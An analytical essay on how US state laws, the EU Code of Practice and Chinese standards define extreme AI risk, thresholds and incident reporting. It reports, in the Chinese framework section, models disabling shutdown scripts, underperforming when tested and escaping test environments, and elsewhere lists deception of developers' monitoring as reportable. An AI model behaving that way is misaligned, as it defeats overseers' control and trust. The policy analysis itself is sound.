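# How extreme AI risk is defined, and whether rival states and companies can agree on what counts

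## What would rivals have to agree on to share a definition of extreme AI risk?

Extreme AI risk is the class of AI-related harms that a law, company policy or international agreement singles out as severe enough for special treatment. Most definitions include two kinds of harm. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause very large harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside the direction of the people responsible for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios that range from accidental to intentional and from one AI system to many.

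Agreement between the United States and China would matter most, because their companies build the strongest models. Their governments began arranging talks on AI in 2026 while competing hard over the same technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He also mentioned a channel the two had agreed on for alerting each other to serious incidents.

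AI companies are rivals too, both within and between countries. A company that holds a model back for more safety testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this a race to the bottom, in which competition drives everyone to cut precautions. More than 100 experts contributed to that report, and the governments and organisations that nominated its advisory panel include China but not the United States. A common definition of extreme risk could slow this race, because each company would know that its competitors have to stop at the same point. For now, companies mostly write their own definitions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These policies set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

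### What the definition is for

Rivals could use a shared definition to decide what to test, what to report, what to forbid, and when to warn each other. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) already bases several duties on a single definition. Large developers must publish how they test for catastrophic harm and report certain incidents to a state office (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

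These jobs need very different amounts of precision. Two governments can exchange testing methods with only a rough list of worries in common, but a ban needs a much more precise definition because each side will want to know whether the other has broken it. Diplomats use "red line" for an AI ability, behaviour or use that the parties ban altogether. For example, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). To apply that rule, the parties would have to decide what taking part means. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switches the system on.

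American commentators disagree about whether the talks should aim at red lines. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the two governments could define them in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think both men ask too much too early. They would have technical experts exchange risk assessments and testing protocols, and leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Their model is a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's restraint seems to have depended on the other's, so neither needed a way of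 checking. The model doesn't cover cases where a company or government holds back only because its rival does. Somebody then has to be able to tell whether the rival is really holding back, which makes the details of the definition matter.

### The six parts

A hypothetical rule might bar companies from releasing any model that gives an untrained person decisive help, beyond what an internet search would give, with an attack that kills more than 100 people. A government institute would run a controlled trial to decide whether a model gives such help. The rule has six parts, and rivals who accept five of them can still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they disagree on the sixth.

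| Part | What the parties have to settle | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Which events belong in the class at all | Deaths in a deliberate attack |
| Severity floor | The least harm that counts, in deaths, injuries or money | More than 100 deaths |
| AI's contribution | How far AI must have helped to cause the harm | "Decisive help" |
| Baseline | What to compare the AI's help with | An internet search |
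| Test | Which measurement shows that a model has crossed the line | A controlled trial |
| Judge | Whose verdict counts | A government institute |

Agreeing on which kinds of harm count is probably easy for CBRN weapons, but proposed lists differ on other harms. MacCarthy and Schonander propose starting with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. Their short list omits loss of control, although their suggested remedies include techniques for keeping models under control. The same term can also have different meanings. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for harms that arise when AI changes how people and institutions behave, and warn readers that European Union law gives the term a different meaning.

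To set a severity floor, the parties must agree on a number, whether injuries count alongside deaths, whether financial losses count at all, and whether the harm has to come from one event. A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of two million people costs $2 billion. It would clear a $1 billion floor if the parties treat it as one event, but not if they treat it as two million separate events.

AI's contribution to an attack is hard to separate from other causes. An attacker may use a model to solve the hardest step of a plan or merely to translate an email, and probably also uses ordinary tools such as a phone and a van. Lawmakers and analysts therefore use words such as "materially", "significantly" and "decisive", which all leave room for argument. Researchers have a more exact concept called uplift, which is how much more able a person is to do something harmful with AI than without it.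 In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model and another group something else, such as the internet alone, and compare how well the groups perform the same task.

Uplift, though, depends on the baseline it is measured against. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that AI developers use several. Some compare a model with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or competitors' models. The choice of baseline can hide a large total increase. Suppose each new model raises an untrained person's score on some dangerous task by five points over the model before it. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor will report a five-point rise every time. After six models the score will have risen by thirty points, though no single release looked alarming.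 Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" pattern and add that comparison with competitors can make it worse, because each company can use another's new model to justify its own.

A test fixes how risk is measured. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a clear standard to aim for, which is that a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on one model. A threshold that comes with such a test and a named judge is an operational threshold. The choice of judge matters because, under most safety frameworks, the company that built the model also decides whether it has crossed the line. Competitors have little reason to believe that company's verdict, and foreign governments have even less. Between states, the difficulty is partly one of staffing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic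 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the American and Chinese leaders' endorsement of talks produces "a channel rather than a process".

### Outcome, capability, incident

People may define extreme risk in terms of outcomes, capabilities or incidents. An outcome is a result in the world, such as many deaths. A capability is something a model can do, such as help a person cause those deaths. An incident is an event that has already happened. Agreeing on outcomes is easy, but it helps less than one might hope with agreeing on capabilities or incidents.

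Suppose that states A and B both define a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people as an extreme outcome. A company in A then tests a new model on untrained volunteers, who score 20 percent on a planning exam with only an internet search, 44 percent with an older model that anyone can download, and 46 percent with the new one. Officials in both states read these results. Those in A compare the new model with the internet search, see a gain of 26 percentage points, and conclude that the model poses an extreme risk. Those in B compare it with the downloadable model, see a gain of 2 points, and conclude that it does not.

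A month later, police in B arrest a man who had asked the new model for help with this kind of attack. He had made no progress, and nobody was harmed. A's government learns of the arrest from a newspaper and demands to know why B sent no warning. B answers that no incident had taken place. The two states never agreed on a notification trigger, the condition under which one party must tell another that an incident has happened. Their sincere agreement about epidemics does not help them settle it now.

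The reason, I would guess, is not hard to find in the incentives: condemning an epidemic costs a government nothing.

A limit on AI capabilities can keep a particular company's product off the market this year, and a duty to report incidents requires a government to tell its rival about failures that embarrass it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual harm from potential harm in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). It classes events that cause actual harm, in order of severity, as incidents, serious incidents or disasters, and those that could cause harm as hazards or serious hazards. Under that scheme the arrest in B looks like a hazard, and the two states could at least have argued about the right question. But the "incident" category is very wide. In the wording that beSpacific reproduces, it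 includes events in which AI "directly or indirectly" leads to violations of intellectual property rights, which states would not report over an emergency line. The OECD also leaves each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address, and China is not a member.

Even a single legislature can change which incidents count while it works on one bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that amendments to the state's AI bill narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases that actually result in harm.

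### How likely is likely enough

A definition of risk has to account for the probability of harms that have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Older industries put numbers on both. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

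AI legislation has so far described the likelihood of harm in words rather than numbers. California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, so a developer has duties before anyone has come to harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this with New York's RAISE bill, then still a proposal, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The two phrases differ greatly, because a developer can foresee a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, but nobody would ordinarily call it probable.

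Some arithmetic shows what a severity floor does to all this. Let the floor be 100 deaths in a single event, and consider two possible harms over the coming year, with invented figures:

- Faulty AI advice on drug doses kills 40 patients in a hospital network. The chance is 1 in 4, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 40 = 10 deaths.
- An AI-assisted attack kills 2,000 people. The chance is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 deaths.

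The hospital failure has five times the expected loss, and it falls below the floor. Only the attack counts as extreme.

A planner who cared only about expected deaths would call this a mistake. There are two decent replies. The first is that hospitals, courts and medical regulators already know how to respond to 40 deaths, whereas 2,000 at once may overwhelm the institutions that are supposed to respond. The second is that nobody can measure the probability of an attack that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two expected losses would be equal. Rival governments could argue about those odds for years, but they can readily agree that 2,000 deaths is more than 100. The drawback is that the floor excludes frequent, smaller harms, such as ten such hospital failures that together would kill 400 people.

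AI companies mostly avoid estimating the odds by using capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares these with risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself. One example is a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. The Centre therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. It also regards regulators as the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is too much.

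Ziosi and colleagues see a drawback in using capability as a stand-in for risk. A model's capabilities show that a harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on circumstances, including who wants to attack and with what means. The same model may therefore be more dangerous in one country than in another. Two governments that adopt the same capability threshold could be accepting quite different amounts of risk, and the one facing more risk would have a fair reason to ask for a lower threshold.

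## How do American and European laws define it?

California set numerical thresholds for extreme AI risk in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since copied its definition almost word for word. European Union law covers more kinds of harm but sets no minimum number of deaths. American and European lawmakers both let AI companies choose the test for whether a model poses an extreme risk.

### California's definition

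Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm briefing Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its term for extreme risk is "catastrophic risk". Under the enacted wording, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

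- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property would exceed $1 billion.
- This harm would arise from a single incident.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- In the incident, the model would give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or commit certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

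Under the statute, a catastrophic risk requires both the harm and one of the listed model behaviours, so a model that contributes to 500 deaths in some other way poses no catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the casualty figure and the behaviours side by side, as if any one of them were enough. In the earlier example, faulty advice on drug doses killed 40 hospital patients. Even if it had killed 400, it would fall outside the definition as long as doctors were supervising the model, because the model would have done none of the listed things.

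The severity floor is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. People often shorten this, slightly inaccurately, to "50 deaths". A chemical release that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets the floor.

The definition covers a model that helps a person with a CBRN weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model itself acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model throughout an attack that did $3 billion of damage, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because humans supervised the model. It would probably fall inside if the gang had given the model a single instruction and left it unsupervised. This is an odd result for a law about catastrophe, since the damage is the same in both cases.

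Much in the other conditions is also open to legal dispute. The statute defines "property" and "model weight" but not "materially", "expert-level" or "single incident".

### What California leaves out

The definition has three exclusions. One covers information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot defend its model by pointing out that another company's model already gives the same answer. California's lawmakers chose the same baseline as state A in the earlier example, which compared a new model with an internet search, rather than state B, which compared it with a downloadable model.

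The exclusion works best for plain facts. But a model may also gather facts from forty public documents, put them in order and correct a user's mistakes along the way. The words "substantially similar form" don't settle whether the exclusion covers such guidance, which was not public even though each fact was.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful military and intelligence uses fall outside it. State legislatures have little power over federal agencies anyway. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, likewise excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither law would therefore help to interpret what the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen about humans taking part in military decisions.

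The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This mostly repeats a condition already in the definition, but it presumably reassures developers whose models are one of many components in someone else's product. Under a further provision, falls in share prices do not count as property damage. Without it, a stock market decline could have met the $1 billion threshold.

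### Incidents have a lower floor

SB 53 has a separate definition for events that developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
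- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a developer must report tampering with model weights or loss of control if it injures even one person. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", and experts disagree about what it means. A developer must also report a model that deceives it, even if nobody is hurt. But if a user gets a model's help with a chemical weapon and kills 20 people, the developer seems to have no duty to report, because 20 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk.

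A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it sees an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, which removes some of the embarrassment that discourages reporting. State officials may pass the reports to the federal government but do not have to. If they don't, Washington may not learn of an incident and so could not alert Beijing through the channel Bessent described.

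### Bargaining over the numbers

Lawmakers settled on the figure of 50 late. The version of SB 1047 that the legislature sent to Newsom in 2024 covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, and, for some kinds of harm, damage of at least $500 million. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 contains no such ban. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a model, but it lets them choose their own capability thresholds.

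The definition changed a good deal between that July analysis and the final law.

| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| What counts as one event | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
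| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
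| Deception of the developer | Reportable whenever it happens outside a test | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Lowering the casualty figure from 100 people to 50 widened the definition, while most of the other changes narrowed it. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The committee's list of changes includes new exemptions, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of independent audits, but not the lower casualty figure. Perhaps that change made little difference to the companies. The attacks that worry lawmakers most would kill far more than 100 people, so few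 events would fall between the two thresholds.

The wording around the number probably matters more. The July version would have counted the earlier example, a fraud against two million people, as one "scheme" if the model ran it with little human intervention. Under the enacted law, SB 53, a prosecutor would have to argue that two million thefts were a single incident. The July version would also have required a developer to report the theft of its model weights by a foreign intelligence service. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft unless someone is hurt, even though a rival state would want those weights.

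Lawmakers also dropped the July version's separate definition of "dangerous capability", which meant a model's capacity to do things such as give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. An official could have checked for that capacity without estimating how many people might die. The final law moves these abilities into the definition of "catastrophic risk", where they appear only as part of an incident that crosses the severity floor. Developers must still set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

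### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, defining a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

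The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the behaviours and exclusions, and California's list of critical safety incidents. The main difference in reporting is the deadline, which in New York is 72 hours after developers determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

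Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms this, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, the same requirement of a single incident, and the same behaviours and exclusions. Developers again have 72 hours to report. From 2028 they must also hire independent auditors, a requirement that California's lawmakers had dropped. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law's duties on safety frameworks and transparency, but the law gives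 them no common test for deciding that a model is too dangerous.

The agreement between the three states is weaker evidence for the number 50 than it appears, because New York gave up its own figure under pressure from its governor and Illinois modelled its law on the other two. Nobody seems to have worked out from scratch how many casualties make a catastrophe. More encouragingly for international agreement, the three laws show that governments can adopt a neighbour's definition without reopening the argument behind it, especially when companies would rather comply with one text than three.

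Officials in each state could still interpret shared terms such as "materially contribute" differently. Reports go to an emergency agency in California, to a new office within the financial regulator in New York, and to an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. California has arranged a yearly review of some definitions, starting by January 2027, but it covers only the terms that decide which models and companies the law applies to, not the casualty floor or the list of behaviours.

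### Federal definitions

In all three states, officials can let a company follow federal incident-reporting requirements instead of the state's if the federal ones are at least roughly as strict. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable independent audits.

In federal policy, an October 2023 executive order by Joe Biden came close to defining extreme AI risk. It singled out models that could pose serious risks to security, for example by substantially lowering the barriers to CBRN weapons for non-experts, enabling powerful cyber operations, or evading human control through deception. The order set no minimum number of casualties and described what models can do, so officials could have applied it before anyone was harmed. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

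A bill in Congress would also classify systems by their traits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Under California's SB 53, a developer would have to dispute whether its model might contribute to a harm of a certain size. Under the bill, the dispute would be over whether a system has a forbidden trait, so a company could lose it without having endangered anybody.

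### Europe's "systemic risk"

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the legal definition and turns it into a procedure for companies. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses and products that build on the model.

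Part of this definition changes as the technology advances, unlike a minimum of 50 casualties. A model that matches the best today may be far behind in two years. On a literal reading, its capabilities would then no longer be "high-impact", although they would be as useful to an attacker as before.

The EU definition sets no minimum number of casualties, and neither Samwald and colleagues nor the Act's drafters used a monetary threshold instead. The Code's drafters were evidently willing to use numbers elsewhere. They describe the outside attackers that companies should guard against as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

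In place of a floor, the Code has a list of four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN attacks or accidents, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the harm they could do.
- Loss of control, which the Code describes as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
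- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

California's definition has no equivalent to the Code's entry on manipulation. The Code's cyber entry also covers attacks in which a person directs the model from start to finish, so the hypothetical gang's attack would count even if its members supervised the model throughout. Loss of control, as the Code defines it, does not require any casualties.

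Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The examples they must consider include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, public mental health and non-human welfare. Several of these could do great harm without causing any single incident with more than 50 victims. Because the category is so broad, two companies may in good faith list different risks.

### Measurable limits that companies set themselves

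Under the Code, a company must be more precise about how much risk it will accept. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. It must also add a safety margin, partly because its tests may have understated what the model can do. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced that risk. The Code goes further than SB 53 because it ties whether a company can release a model to a measurement.

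But each company chooses its own tiers, so the limits are measurable but not shared across the industry. Suppose one company sets a limit at a 20-point rise in untrained people's scores on a dangerous planning task, and another sets it at 40 points. If both test models that produce a 30-point rise, the first has to stop and add safeguards, while the second may carry on. Both may be following the Code, provided each can justify its limit.

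The EU can at least compare these justifications, because companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code also calls for evaluations that other researchers could reproduce. An official who sees limits of 20 and 40 points can ask why they differ. Over time, such questions might produce a common threshold, though the Code sets no date for one.

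The Code's treatment of baselines is more lenient than California's in one respect. A company need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. This exemption concerns security measures rather than which risks count, and it is reasonable there because a thief would gain little. But it means that releasing one open model can reduce the precautions the Code requires for others, which California's exclusion for public information does not do.

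### What Europe counts as a serious incident

Reporting in Europe starts much lower than in California. Samwald and colleagues set deadlines for a first report according to the harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
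| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The model may be involved directly or indirectly, and a suspicion that it was involved is enough if it is reasonably likely to be correct. A theft of weights that hurts nobody is reportable in Europe but not under SB 53. The Code uses the term "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Companies must consider near misses in their risk assessments and include any related patterns they have found in their incident reports. To make companies less reluctant to report, the drafters state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

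A low reporting threshold, such as one death with indirect AI involvement, may bring officials many reports of events that nobody would call extreme. The EU gets around this by separating a "serious incident", which companies must report, from "systemic risk", which they must prevent. If negotiators used the reporting list to define extreme risk, their definition would be very broad.

### Who has signed, and what is in force

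The Code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign it must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the timetable in the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027.

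The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. The list includes no major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Code has therefore brought together several commercial rivals, nearly all of them Western, over the objections of one of the two governments whose agreement matters most.

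In the United States, only California's law is fully in effect as of early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect within weeks, although Illinois's requirement to publish a safety framework does not begin until 2028.

### Which models the laws cover

All these laws also use computing power to decide which models they cover, although it doesn't measure danger. The three states cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, a figure that also appeared in Biden's order. They place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be covered in Europe but is exempt in California, whatever it can do.

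These thresholds are convenient because a company can count operations before it tests anything, but they become outdated quickly. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety rules say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the EU threshold within a few years. California's legislature worries that a threshold may also cover too few models. It acknowledges in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Until such legislation passes, a model trained with less computing power than the threshold could help someone kill thousands of people without falling under the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

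## How do Chinese government documents and laboratories define it?

Chinese officials worry about many of the same dangers as American and European lawmakers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. However, they group these with a much wider set of risks, including threats to ideology and foreign restrictions on chip sales. Researchers in Shanghai have set thresholds that look more like Western ones, but no binding Chinese rule seems to require companies to follow them.

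### Three versions of a government framework

The main government text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) names the national computer emergency response centre as joint issuer of version 2.0, and Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the drafters of version 3.0 included companies and two bodies for cyberspace research and data protection (*《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

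No version of the framework is a law. The regulator called version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee in an announcement that Geopolitechs translates in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is "not mandatory", but that regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products. A Chinese company therefore has some reason to comply, even though it would break no law by refusing.

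| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of risk | Flaws in the technology; risks from its use | Adds "derivative" risks to society and the environment | Keeps all three, with sections on AI agents and robots |
| Grading | Calls for grades, and for registering systems above an unstated threshold | Three factors and five levels | Keeps the three factors |
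| AI beyond human control | A future risk, filed under ethics | A possible sudden leap in intelligence, with self-awareness | Also covers present-day models that deceive testers or resist shutdown |

Version 2.0 changed the most. Sheehan and Singer note that it added material on jobs and on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that it covers catastrophic risk at greater length. It also introduced the grading method, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises. An official considers the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and its scale of use, then rates the risk at one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

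None of these factors is a count of victims, so a system can receive the top grade before it has hurt anyone. California's legislators instead set a minimum severity. The Chinese method avoids arguments about how many people a hypothetical attack would kill, but it leaves a lot to the official's judgement. TC260 also wants sector regulators to adapt the grades to their fields. A health regulator and a financial regulator could then grade the same model differently, and a foreign government would have trouble knowing which grade to treat as China's.

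### "Loss of control" over weapons

One heading in version 2.0 is 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, which the English version translates as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It refers to weapons knowledge escaping control, which can happen even when the AI does exactly what its user asks. A foreign negotiator could easily misread it as referring to loss of control over the AI itself.

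*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), quotes the explanation under that heading. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which include the basic theory of these weapons. If a model can also search outside documents, extremists may use it to learn how to design, make and use such weapons. Existing controls on the weapons would then fail. English-language policies call this misuse.

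A year earlier, TC260 itself used the more familiar label, listing the same danger under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The committee worried that AI would greatly reduce "the capability requirements for non-experts" who want such weapons. This describes uplift, and it closely resembles the passage in Biden's executive order about lowering the barriers for non-experts. On this point the two countries' wording was closer in 2024 than in 2025. The Chinese list of weapons also differs slightly from the English abbreviation CBRN, with missiles in place of radiological weapons.

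Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" in the sense an English reader would expect. It says AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Its remedies mix the two senses. Under a heading about "loss-of-control AI risks", it calls for tighter rules on who may use AI in weapons-related fields, "so as to prevent misuse".

The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), means only that control has failed, without specifying who had control or over what. To a government, a terrorist with a weapons recipe and a machine that ignores orders are alike in that the authorities have lost control of something dangerous. This may be why the drafters saw no need for two terms. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua entry, says Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China,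 described an article in May 2026 whose Chinese authors used the term very broadly, warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems.

Other Chinese experts distinguish misuse from loss of control. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (a Tsinghua report on non-state actors and AI), use *lanyong* (滥用), the ordinary word for misuse, when they write about terrorists. So the confusion comes from how particular documents use the words, and careful drafting could remove it. Otherwise, two governments could promise to warn each other about "loss of control" and mean different events. Chinese officials might include a terrorist learning about nerve agents from a chatbot that worked normally, while American officials might mean only a model escaping its operators.

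TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already disabled a shutdown script and kept working, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Other models reportedly broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. These cases resemble the deception that developers must report in California, though the passage sets no reporting deadline. The framework treats such behaviour as a flaw in the technology and separately lists AI that escapes human control among the risks to society.

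### What *anquan* covers

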